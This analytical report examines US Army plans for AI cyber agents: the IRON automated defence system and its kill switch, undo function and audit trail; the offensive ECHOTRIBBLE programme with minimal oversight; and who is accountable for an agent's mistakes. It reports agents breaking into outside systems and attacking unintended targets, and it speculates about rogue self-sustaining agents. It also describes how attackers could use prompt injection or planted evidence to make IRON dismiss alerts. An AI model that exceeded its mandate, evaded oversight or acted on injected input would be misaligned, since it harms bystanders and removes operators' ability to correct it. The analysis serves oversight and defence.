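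IRON would produce fewer wrong responses if other tools filtered its input well. If they passed on only 10,000 of the million events, including all 10 intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 wrong responses a day instead of 1,000. A supplier's quoted rate therefore means little unless the supplier also specifies whether it applies to raw events or filtered alerts.

### Adjustable thresholds and response tiers

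Administrators could raise IRON's threshold to reduce wrong responses, but IRON would then miss more intrusions. If a stricter setting cut the wrong responses to one a day and the right ones from nine to six, IRON would usually be right when it acted, but it would leave four intrusions a day for people to find.

With 1,000 wrong responses for every 9 right ones, acting on every alarm makes sense only if waiting for a person does about 111 times as much harm as a mistaken response. That might be true of a brief block on an unknown address, but probably not of isolating a server. With 10 wrong responses for every 9 right ones, waiting needs to do only slightly more harm than a mistaken response.

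Response tiers let administrators require higher confidence for more disruptive actions. The Army has not published its tiers, but they might look like this.

| IRON's confidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | Open a ticket for an analyst |
| 60% to 90% | Block an outside address for an hour |
| 90% to 99% | Isolate an office laptop |
| Above 99% | Isolate a server after a one-minute wait |

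Such a scheme works only if IRON's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that IRON is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Software tuned on a test network full of attacks will tend to be overconfident on a network with fewer attacks. The Army wants administrators to be able to audit and change the thresholds. They could audit them by comparing IRON's past confidence with what analysts later found.

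Even perfect calibration would not solve the depot's problem, because IRON's confidence concerns the intruder, and the decision also depends on the shipment. IRON might correctly assign a 99.5% probability that an intruder controls the server when the better response would be to block the intruder's address and leave the server running until the shipment had left.

Tiers based on the type of action can also be wrong for particular cases. Blocking an outside address for an hour could be serious if the address belongs to the haulage company that collects the depot's supplies. A sensible scheme would put some machines and addresses in a higher tier regardless of the action. Somebody would have to keep the list of them current, since the depot's server might belong on it only during the week of the shipment.

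### The audit trail

The Army wants IRON to record every action it takes by creating or updating a service ticket, an entry in the system that technical staff use to track problems. If depot staff call the help desk about a dead server, the person who answers could see that IRON had isolated it, when, and perhaps why. This is better than the unsupervised case, where staff would not know whether a fault, an enemy or an agent had caused the outage.

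Tickets help only if people read them. In the example with 1,000 wrong responses a day, reviewing one day's tickets at five minutes each would take 84 hours, or the full-time work of 10 to 11 people. With 10 wrong responses a day, it would take one person about an hour and a half. Reviewers would also have to resist automation bias, since each ticket would already contain IRON's verdict.

The requirement also has a gap. It covers only actions taken, so an intrusion that IRON dismissed as a false positive might never get a ticket. A reviewer would need to sample those dismissals to find missed intruders. The Army could close the gap by having IRON record every alert it dismisses, along with its confidence and the context it used.

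### The kill switch and the undo function

The "master kill switch" would let administrators stop pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds, according to DefenseScoop. It is useful mainly if IRON holds serious actions in a queue for a fixed time or until someone approves them.

Suppose a faulty software update makes healthy servers look infected. IRON selects one for isolation every ten seconds and waits a minute before acting on each. If an operator uses the switch after five minutes, it cancels the six isolations still waiting, but about 24 servers are already offline. As described, the switch also may not stop low-tier actions, such as a large number of temporary firewall blocks.

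For completed actions, the Army wants an "undo" function that reverses the commands IRON has sent to the security tools. It could reconnect the 24 servers, probably much faster than technicians could one at a time. Patches are harder to reverse. Removing one may require another restart, and it reopens the weakness that the patch closed.

Reversing the command does not undo the effects it has already had. Suppose IRON cuts off the depot's server at 3:00, a unit tries to send an order for spare parts at 3:10, and the supply truck leaves at 3:30. If an operator reverses the isolation at 4:00, the server reconnects, but the unit still has to notice that its order failed and send it again, and the parts must wait for another truck.

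Reversing an automated action can also be a mistake. An operator under pressure from angry depot staff might reconnect a server that IRON had isolated for good reason, and let the intruder back in. The operator would need to see the evidence for the isolation as well as the button that reverses it.

Testing a response beforehand could prevent some of these errors. McPhail told the August conference that she would like industry to supply a digital twin, or detailed simulated copy, of the Army's network. If the twin recorded which systems depend on one another, operators could learn from it that isolating one server would also stop the depot's ordering system. But a copy that was a week out of date could miss temporary arrangements that matter in a crisis.

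### With a human operator, or without one

The day before the solicitation came out, Pugh treated responses without a human operator as a future possibility. The solicitation describes a more independent system, calling for an "autonomous" capability that can "automatically execute defensive actions". Its description of the kill switch refers to "pending autonomous actions at higher tiers". This implies that IRON could take even serious actions unless somebody stopped it, so a person would be on the loop at most.

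The two descriptions are compatible if the Army is buying a system that can act alone and plans to require human approval for its actions at first. The Army could then allow autonomous action by changing settings, without buying a new product. An administrator who lowered a threshold or removed an approval step could, in a few minutes, change how the Army defends thousands of computers. The authority to change those settings therefore deserves at least as much attention as the decision to buy the system.

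The goal of autonomous defence predates Griffin. Eubank's predecessor, Barrett, said in August 2025 that the Army wanted to use AI for autonomous defensive operations in the long term, according to FedTech. The rules do not yet fit this goal. Pugh acknowledged "different levels of policy and legal questions", and Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said that the Army's policies "don't make sense" for much of what it is trying to do with agents.

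Sok told companies that the Army now responds "at the human speed" and needs to respond "at the machine speed". The Army could gain much of that speed with a person still approving each response. Suppose an analyst needs 40 minutes to investigate an alert and isolate a server. If IRON investigated in ten seconds and an operator took two minutes to approve isolating the server, the response would be about 18 times as fast.

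The benefit shrinks when many attacks arrive at once, as in the April scenario. At two minutes each, one operator would need more than 33 hours to answer 1,000 requests. The Army could group similar requests so that an operator could approve one response for 200 laptops with the same infection, but a mistake would then affect all 200. When attacks spread faster than any operator can answer, the case for letting IRON act alone is strong, provided its actions are mild and easy to reverse. This is true even without the greater appetite for risk that Pugh suggested for wartime.

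### Agents as targets of attack

Sok warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack, and that warning applies to IRON itself. He called OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face a "reality check" and asked his audience to consider what adversaries could do on purpose.

IRON would be a valuable target because its account can command security tools across the network. An intruder who took over that account could isolate healthy computers or open a path through a firewall, and the commands would appear to come from a trusted defender. Connecting agents to more tools and data makes them more useful, but each connection needs protection.

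The base-rate table would also be less reassuring if an adversary planted false evidence, even without taking over anything. Ten random false alarms a day would mostly affect unimportant machines, but an adversary who could cause ten would choose the ten servers the Army needed most. IRON might even be working as designed, with the right level of confidence for the evidence it received.

Attackers could also try to keep IRON from acting by staying just below its thresholds or by using prompt injection to get the model to dismiss an alert. If dismissed alerts leave no ticket, nobody would have an obvious reason to review them.

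The Army wants IRON to operate under zero trust, an approach to security that assumes intruders are already inside the network and therefore checks each request. That should help against an impostor who lacks IRON's credentials, but much less when the real IRON, with valid credentials, sends a harmful command because somebody has fed it false evidence. Caps on how many machines IRON can isolate in an hour would limit the damage in both cases, if the security tools enforced the caps independently of IRON.

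### Letting Panoptic Junction act

The Army also wants Panoptic Junction, a tool ARCYBER developed to monitor networks for malicious activity, to respond to the threats it detects. Pugh said in August 2026 that it "does a really good job of identifying potential threats", and then asked how the Army could "allow that to take action". AFCEA places this work in the second ARDS line of effort, alongside the deception agents.

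According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, the tool first uses the department's system authorisation records and intelligence on current threats to identify the most important risks to that part of the network. A second set of AI functions then searches the event logs for signs of those risks, so the tool can look for different things on a depot's server and on a general's laptop.

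The prototype had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity, according to FedTech. Barrett said that anything it missed was either a failed attack or behaviour that could count as benign. If so, the misses were less worrying than they first appear. Using 87% instead of 90% in the base-rate example would barely change the result, because the false-alarm rate matters far more. Neither article gives that rate, but reducing false positives was one of the aims of the pilot that followed, so the developers evidently thought the prototype produced too many.

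The tool is meant to catch intruders who "live off the land", which means using programs already on a computer, such as administrative tools, instead of bringing in their own malicious software. False positives are especially hard to avoid with this technique because an administrator repairing the depot's server at three in the morning may run the same commands as an intruder. If a tool that only detects intrusions confused the two, the result would be a phone call, but a tool with permission to isolate the server could lock out the administrator during the repair.

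Pugh did not say whether Panoptic Junction would send its commands through IRON. If Panoptic Junction had its own connection to the security tools, the Army would need to give it a separate kill switch and undo function, or make sure IRON's controls covered it.

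## Agents in offensive operations

ARCYBER needs permission from higher up to use an AI agent to attack an adversary's network or break into another country's machines. It can largely decide for itself what its agents do on machines it controls, including when they defend the Army's own network.

### Who can order a cyberattack

Authority for a US military cyberattack starts with the president and passes through the defence secretary to US Cyber Command or another combatant command, a joint headquarters responsible for a region or a type of operation. The Army mainly supplies the people. Soldiers from the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade may carry out an attack, but they normally do so under US Cyber Command's direction. ARCYBER's commander has traditionally also led a joint headquarters that directs cyber operations supporting certain regional commands. When Eubank talks about attacking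 networks, he may mean work he oversees in that second role.

The department's senior cyber policy official, Assistant Secretary of War Katherine Sutton, is outside this chain. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee on 21 April that she supervises policy and has authority over how US Cyber Command organises and equips its forces, but not over its operations.

Presidents have differed in how many decisions about offensive cyber operations they keep for themselves. Under a directive that President Obama signed in 2012, an operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with the classified National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The Pentagon's general counsel later said that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive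 operations. The Biden administration reportedly revised it in 2022, and public accounts give only an outline of the present rules.

Military doctrine adds its own requirements. The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12, the manual on cyberspace operations, calls for a properly coordinated order for each offensive mission, and for careful thought about its scope, rules of engagement and objectives. A federal law on notifying Congress shows what staff estimate beforehand. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 48 hours about certain operations against foreign targets, including those with a medium or high rating for any of these:

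- collateral effects, meaning harm to systems other than the target
- intelligence gain or loss, for instance if the attack would expose a source the United States was using
- political retaliation
- detection, when the operation is supposed to stay secret

Collateral effects are much harder to estimate when an agent chooses its own route to a target. If human operators plan to go through four particular machines, staff can try to find out who owns them and what else runs on them. If the agent picks the machines as it goes, staff must either consider every route it might take or approve the operation without that information.

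### What ARCYBER has said about attacks

US Cyber Command was using advanced software in its operations centre well before ARCYBER had a task force for agents. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that two of the three 20-foot screens there usually showed a feed from Project IKE, a secretive programme that the Center called "a radical leap forward".

ARCYBER itself has disclosed very little. In August, Eubank included attacking among the activities in which humans were "in and on the loop". When he discussed guardrails in October, he spoke of defending "the network" but "attacking a network", as Lawrence quoted him. The switch from "the" to "a" may mean he had other people's networks in mind, but he could also have been thinking of the agentic red team. He gave no example of an agent attacking an adversary.

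### ECHOTRIBBLE

A week after that speech, on 19 October, The Intercept published Biddle's article on ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to develop agents that find and "neutralize" targets in computer networks. He had obtained documents that ARCYBER circulated to potential contractors. In answers to their questions, the command described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It said neutralizing could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". Deleting a threat could also mean removing an enemy's program from a friendly computer, so the agents may have a defensive use as well.

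The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit, runs the programme with ARCYBER's technology centre. CFIC's website states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* (2026), from the Russian trade publication SecurityLab, adds that an operator could set conditions for what the agent attacks and when, and the agent would then make some of the decisions itself. It would also report to the Army as little as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*.

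The programme is at an early stage. At an event in Augusta on 24 June, the organisers presented the idea to 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 white papers, and five companies gave presentations between 6 and 8 October. An assessment team chose one on the last day. CFIC has not named the company, and the contract was still pending in October.

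According to Stanciuc, the June slides listed a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If the chosen company needs six months after its selection, it will not deliver a prototype before April 2027. No public report of a working prototype seems to have appeared by early December, and SecurityLab found no public evidence that the Army uses such agents in real attacks.

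Biddle asked ARCYBER, among other things, how the Army would prevent the software from doing damage by accident. ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept, as *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) also noted.

### Whether the programme contradicts Eubank's assurance

Eubank said on 12 October that "all work right now" had a human in the loop. The assessment team had picked its bid four days earlier, but nobody has reported that any ECHOTRIBBLE agent was working by then, so the programme does not contradict his statement. He also said the command would give its agents more freedom over time as they earned it through training.

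"Minimal human oversight" might also describe what the software must be able to do, rather than how the Army will use it. Even if a tool can work for a week without instructions, its operators could still require it to get approval every ten minutes. This reading is less convincing because the software is also required to report back only rarely, and an operator cannot refuse or interrupt an action without hearing about it in time.

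If the Army used ECHOTRIBBLE as the documents describe, Eubank's statement could stay true only in the very broad sense that a person is in the loop because they chose the target, as with some fire-and-forget missiles. But a missile usually flies to its target within minutes, whereas an agent might work for days on other people's computers.

In April, a US Cyber Command official promised never to unleash a "human-out-of-the-loop tool". That promise may also apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, since Cyber Command would probably direct an attack with it. The command could use the tool with minimal oversight and keep that promise only if it counts choosing a target in advance as keeping a human in the loop.

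### Control through limits set in advance

When an agent is out of contact, nobody can approve or watch its actions. Reviewing the mission afterwards would also be difficult. Tom's Hardware reported that the agents would self-destruct on completing a mission, so reviewers would have only what the agent had sent back and any intelligence they could gather about the damage. Humans would control the agent almost entirely through the choice of target and the limits set before launch.

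Suppose an enemy army uses a server to schedule trains that carry ammunition, and a commander sends an agent to disable it. The table lists some limits the commander could set, assuming the agent obeys all of them.

| Limit set before launch | What it prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disable only one named server | Attacks on other servers | The enemy has moved the train schedule, and the server now holds a clinic's records |
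| Act only when ammunition trains start moving | An attack before the fighting begins | An exercise sets off the trigger |
| Disable the server for no more than 12 hours | A permanent shutdown | The clinic has no records for 12 hours |
| End the mission after three days | An attack weeks later | The two sides agree a ceasefire on the second day |
| Stop after six hours without contact | A long period without supervision | The enemy ends the mission by blocking contact |

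If a ceasefire is agreed after an operation begins, a commander can easily call human operators and cancel the attack. If an agent is carrying out the attack and checks for messages once a day, a cancellation sent at a random moment takes 12 hours on average to reach it, and could take 24. More frequent contact would shorten the delay but give the enemy more chances to notice the agent. The commander therefore has to decide before launch how long a delay to accept for the sake of secrecy.

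Limits of this kind have worked on older software. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel, infected tens of thousands of computers but did little damage to most of them because its developers wrote it to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. They also gave it an expiry date in June 2012. NotPetya, which Russia's military released against Ukraine in 2017, had no comparable limit and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

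Stuxnet used fixed code that gave the same result on the same equipment. An AI model is less predictable when judging whether it has found the right server, and an adversary could try to fool it with a convincing copy. The Army could leave the final check to ordinary software, which would compare the server with a description the commander had approved and block the attack if anything differed. The agent's route to the server is harder to control this way, because nobody can describe beforehand every machine that the agent might encounter and should leave alone.

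### Objections from three researchers

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that, given the known failures of current AI, giving autonomous systems "a mandate to 'neutralize threats' is incredibly dangerous". He added that AI systems had knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets.

Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably oppose many less risky uses too. But his factual point is well supported, because agents that AI companies were testing in 2026 did break into outside organisations. It is harder to establish what those agents knew.

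His worry about the mandate depends partly on who decides what counts as a threat. ARCYBER wants agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", which could mean that people name the targets and the agent locates them, or that the agent decides for itself what is a target. Because the triggers are preset, people would probably make at least the main choice. But a trigger as loose as "any server that supports enemy logistics" would leave most of that choice to the agent, since it could cover a railway, a fuel company or a bank.

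Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant and previously worked on cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government, is more concerned about what an agent does on the way to its target. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. He imagined an agent going through an American water utility because the adversary had staged its operation there, and taking the utility down too. Many small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure have no security professional on staff, he said, and would struggle to recover or even to work out what had happened.

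Sutton's testimony makes his scenario more plausible. She told Congress that China's strategy focuses on putting disruptive capabilities inside sensitive US infrastructure, and that two groups of state-sponsored hackers had stayed there even after defenders discovered them. An agent that pursued such hackers could end up attacking a system inside the United States, where the military has much less authority to act.

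The risk of disruption grows with the number of machines an agent passes through. If an agent passes through 50 machines and has an independent 1% chance of disrupting something important on each, the chance of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the chance per machine would have to be at most about one in 1,000. A commander would need to test the agent on many machines to be confident of a rate that low, and test machines may not resemble the old, badly documented systems at a real water utility.

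William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation who studies military AI, doubts that the agents would have enough judgement. He told The Intercept that the AI now available to the public lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He sees a real chance that a powerful machine without judgement will pursue the goal people give it in a way they did not intend, if the software around it is badly built.

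In the railway example, a soldier who opened the server and found patients' records would probably stop and call someone. Today's best models might well recognise the records too, but an agent could still go ahead because the server was on its list, and with little contact it could not easily ask anyone. Marcellino's objection is narrower than Krueger's, since good engineering around the model could answer at least part of it. For example, engineers could require the agent to abandon the mission whenever it found something the commander had not expected. The agent would then fail more often, and the Army would have to accept that.

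A more speculative danger is that an agent never stops. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that rogue agents able to sustain themselves could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, and could pursue unpredictable objectives. An agent built to hide from an enemy might also be hard for the Army to find. An expiry date would help if the agent could not change it.

### The case for offensive agents

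US officials argue that waiting is also dangerous. Sutton told the House committee that countries which adopt AI first will gain an advantage even over "fast followers", and that the department must use it "across the range of cyber operations". She said that threat actors in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI, and cited a February report from Google that attackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of an operation.

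In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, attackers used agents to carry out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations against about 30 targets, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. A military that required a person at every step would have trouble working as fast. It could still have people make the few most important decisions, as the attackers apparently did.

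Sutton argued that defense alone is no longer enough and that cyber operations can achieve strategic effects "without boots on the ground". This is probably the best argument for a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE. Disabling the railway server for 12 hours could delay the ammunition without bombing the line or risking a pilot. Even if the agent sometimes disabled the wrong server, it might do less harm than the air strike it replaced. The argument is weaker when the alternative is no attack, or a human team that could disable the same server under closer supervision.

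There is also a practical reason to let the agent work without contact with its operators. A wartime enemy will try to cut communications, and an agent that has to wait for approval could become useless just when a commander needs it. Human operators depend on a connection too, so in some places the Army may have to choose between using an agent with little supervision and running no cyber operation at all.

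Sutton did not mention ECHOTRIBBLE in her prepared statement, and some of what she said fits it poorly. She expected AI to automate work in "lower risk areas" so that people could focus on the most specialised skills, but attacks on another state's systems could provoke retaliation and so do not seem lower risk. She also wanted the department to adopt the most advanced AI "urgently, yet with the appropriate safeguards", but did not specify any safeguards for attacks.

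Her warning about the security of AI itself applies strongly to offensive agents. She told the committee that models are vulnerable throughout their supply chains, from poisoned training data to manipulation during use. An adversary who tampered with ECHOTRIBBLE's model could make the agent leave its target alone or attack a friendly system, and operators who had little contact with it might be slow to notice. Checking for such tampering is more important because US Cyber Command is open to models from any country.

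## Accountability for what an agent does

When an AI agent disconnects a server, the agent does the act in the sense that its instruction takes the server off the network. A person is responsible for the harm that follows if preventing it was their job, or if it is fair to blame them for it. A person is accountable for the harm if someone can demand an explanation from them and impose consequences, such as a reprimand or removal from command.

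The person who does something, the person to blame for it and the person who has to answer for it can be different people. If a soldier follows a faulty checklist and disables a radio, the soldier does the act, the officer who wrote the checklist is probably to blame, and the unit's commander has to explain it to a general. An agent can do the act and log its reasons, which would help an investigator, but nobody can demote it.

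The Army already has two standards of accountability, only one of which requires proof of fault. Commanders are responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, and a general can relieve a commander for a "loss of confidence" without proving wrongdoing. To convict someone of dereliction of duty, however, a court-martial must find that the accused knew or should have known of the duty and neglected it. An assurance that a human is accountable for an agent could refer to either standard.

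### The Pentagon's position

A Defense Department official set out the position in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool, the official said, lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Software cannot bear responsibility.
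2. The operator and the chain of command bear it.
3. So whenever an agent does harm, some person is accountable.

The official stated only the first two, but the third is what makes them reassuring.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least for today's software. The second is a rule the department can simply adopt, though the official limited the responsibility to "lawful use". Disconnecting a healthy Army server by mistake probably breaks no law, so the statement does not strictly cover an agent that does so. Under the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, personnel are responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it, which would include the people who train ARCYBER's agents.

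The official also told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how the department may approve weapons that choose and engage targets without further human intervention.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The passage does not mention an agent that damages the military's own network.

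Two former officials interpret the memorandum more broadly in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says it places accountability with the commanders and agency leaders who already hold authority. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, thinks this approach is right and says experts from both parties have long favoured it. But he says human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

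### Whether anyone could have prevented the harm

The conclusion is easy to defend if being accountable only means having to answer for a harm, because the Army can always name a commander. It is much harder to defend if the accountable person must also deserve the consequences, because that person must have been able to foresee the harm and prevent it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for.

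An officer who approves an agent can foresee that it will make mistakes without knowing which ones. Suppose an agent isolates 200 computers a month, 1% of them by mistake. The officer should expect an average of two mistakes a month, and the chance of at least one is about 87%, but the officer can't tell which computers will be affected. If the depot's server is one of them, the officer is responsible for having accepted that error rate and for any missing precautions, such as a rule protecting important servers. It would be unfair to treat the officer like someone who knew that this server was healthy and cut it off anyway.

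Accountability depends on what people should have found out as well as what they knew. If only actual knowledge counted, a commander could avoid blame by never testing the agent. A fairer test is whether a careful person in the same job would have discovered the problem with the time and access available.

Holding commanders to account even when nobody can prove a fault gives them a reason to pay for testing and to put enough operators on the night shift, and it stops everyone involved from blaming someone else. But officers who lose their careers over mistakes they could not have prevented will learn to avoid agents, or to keep quiet when one goes wrong. The Army could require the commander to explain and repair every such failure, but punish only people who were careless.

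Prevention becomes harder when circumstances change after the last human decision. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and the drones might start hunting for individual tanks nearby. If they then violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. An ARCYBER officer who approves a week-long hunt could be in a similar position a few days into it.

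### The depot server

Suppose a contractor installs a new stock-control program on the depot's server one Friday and forgets to log it. At 3:00 on Saturday morning the host analyst agent detects the program, wrongly classifies it as an intruder's, and sends a notice that it will disconnect the server. The governance board has allowed it to do this after a one-minute wait, during which the operator on duty can object. She is dealing with another agent's alert and does not object, so the agent disconnects the server. Depot staff cannot print their loading lists, and at 5:30 two trucks leave without spare parts that a unit needs. An administrator reconnects the server at 7:00.

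| | What they knew | What they could have done | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The agent was about to isolate a server | Object within a minute, or check on the depot afterwards | A log of when the alert appeared and what else was on her screen |
| Trainers | In 4 of 200 sandbox runs, the agent mistook new, legitimate software for an intruder's | Retrain the agent or warn the board | Test results for that version |
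| Governance board | The agent had passed 98% of its runs | Require approval before the agent isolates a server | Minutes and the written permission |
| Commander | Some isolations would be wrong | Protect critical servers, or put more operators on at night | The signed risk decision and the duty roster |
| Vendor | Its latest model was quicker to flag unfamiliar programs | Tell the Army before supplying it | Release notes, test reports and the contract |

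The supervisor is the easiest person to blame because she was the last one who could have stopped the agent, but she may have had no fair chance to do so. A minute was too short to phone the depot. If her screen did not show what the server was for, she would have had to object to every proposed isolation to be safe, and there would have been little point in letting the agent act. She had much more control over what happened next. If she saw at 3:10 that the agent had cut off a depot and left the matter until morning, she could have prevented the missed shipment by acting sooner.

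The trainers knew about the weakness. If they told the board only that the agent had passed 98% of its runs, they left out the most useful fact, that all four failures involved new software. If they did tell the board this, more of the blame belongs to the board, which could have made the agent ask permission whenever someone had installed a program in the past week. If the board never asked what the failures had in common, not knowing is not a fair excuse.

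The commander has to answer for the missed shipment whatever the investigation finds. But he is at fault only if he neglected something, for example by leaving one operator to watch a dozen agents overnight or ignoring a request to keep agents away from certain servers. If he and everyone else took reasonable care, the mistake was part of the risk he accepted. He should still explain it, fix the problem and perhaps withdraw the agent's permission.

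The vendor is outside the chain of command, so the Army would have to rely on the contract. NSPM-11 requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that secretly changed the model would breach such a clause. If the Army approved the new version and put it on the network without repeating the sandbox tests, most of the responsibility would return to the Army. The same clause would prevent a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault from switching the model off on its own authority, so the vendor could only warn the Army.

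The Army may have no vendor to hold accountable for an agent's mistakes. Task Force Lexington was avoiding commercial frontier models in August. If it runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no outsider can change the model without the Army's help. But licences for such models usually disclaim liability, so the developer would probably owe the Army nothing.

The official position also leaves out the depot. The contractor forgot to log the program, and perhaps nobody at the depot told the network's defenders about the shipment. The trainers knew the agent's weakness, the depot staff knew what was on the trucks, and the supervisor knew that the agent was about to act. Together they had enough information to foresee the harm, but none of them had all of it.

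ARCYBER could close this sort of gap in advance by making one named officer responsible for a list of critical servers, with the power to get information from depots and to block agents from the listed machines. If the depot's server was missing from the list, investigators would know whom to ask, and the officer would have had a real chance to prevent the harm. Merely declaring the operator responsible would not give her that chance.

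Records affect who gets blamed. The system can easily log that an operator let a one-minute timer run out, and will attach her name. The board's reasoning may survive only as a line in the minutes, and the vendor's tests may be in a file the Army has never seen. An investigation that relied on the easiest records to find would therefore tend to blame the most junior person involved. The Army wants the IRON response system to keep an audit trail, but a list of the system's actions would not show what the board knew when it approved them.

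If the command kept the exact version of the agent and the data it read, investigators could rerun the Saturday morning case 100 times in a sandbox, which they can't do with a human error. If the agent isolated the server in 90 of the runs, even one realistic test with newly installed software would probably have exposed the problem. If it did so in only one run, trainers who had tried the same scenario 20 times would have had only about an 18% chance of seeing the mistake.

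### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

The Pentagon's best-known rules on autonomy would not help with the depot case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to systems that are not weapons. Both exclusions probably cover an agent that hunts for intruders on the Army's own network, while only the cyber exclusion would cover an offensive agent like the one planned under ECHOTRIBBLE.

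The exclusion matters because the directive is fairly demanding. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must also be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. If that last rule applied to ARCYBER's agents, they could have to be retested after each retraining.

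Automated network defence might be exempt from the senior reviews even without the cyber exclusion. The directive waives them for some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. IRON would have a similar purpose. Unlike those guns, though, it would isolate the Army's own computers, so its mistakes would mainly harm the people it was protecting.

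NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The revision was still pending when Just Security's article appeared in late July, and the department does not appear to have published one by early December. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days and explain why it was made, but the notice need not be public. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text and its cyber exclusion still stand.

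The memorandum called for an update that respects the chain of command and keeps up with AI, followed by a review every year. It did not order the department to drop the exclusion. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon asked to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the existing version was meant to adapt to new technology, but Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said new inventions could make a policy outdated in six months.

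The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. Its paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that the weapon can be the software that selects targets and directs the force, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The directive would then cover any military agent whose actions could lead to death or destruction. The paper is mainly about software that commands drones. Its definition might cover an agent sent to disable an enemy's railway server, if that counts as destruction, but it probably wouldn't cover one that temporarily disconnected the Army's own depot.

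NSPM-11 also called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which include much of the military's network, and for a classified annex. This part of the memorandum could matter more to ARCYBER. The memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand, so an agent could still count as controllable if an operator noticed that the depot was offline and reconnected the server two hours later.

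### Rules that still apply

The law of war binds the Army whether or not the directive applies. It governs attacks, so it would restrict what an agent could do to a hospital's computers in an enemy country, but it barely applies to a mistake at an American depot. A commander can be criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. That doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A software agent cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that a person was at fault for launching the agent or failing to stop it.

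Pentagon policy also requires lawyers to review new weapons before the military acquires them. The department's law of war manual extends this requirement to weapons that use cyber capabilities, though it does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon. An agent built to disable enemy servers would be a strong candidate for review, but a host analyst agent would not, even though the software it uses to isolate servers could do a lot of damage if it isolated the wrong one.

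The Pentagon's five AI principles cover AI in general, so they still apply to ARCYBER despite the cyber exclusion. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability and governability are the most relevant to the depot.

A traceable AI system needs "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation", and the people who work with it need an appropriate understanding of it. The trainers' sandbox results would be part of the evidence for this. The principle concerns how the department develops and operates AI, but it does not explicitly require a log of every action, so ARCYBER could have excellent design documents and still be unable to establish when the supervisor saw the alert.

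Governability requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Like IRON's kill switch, deactivating an agent could stop a run of mistakes but would not reconnect a server that was already offline. It is also debatable whether the depot agent's behaviour was unintended, because the board had approved isolating servers and the agent isolated the wrong one.

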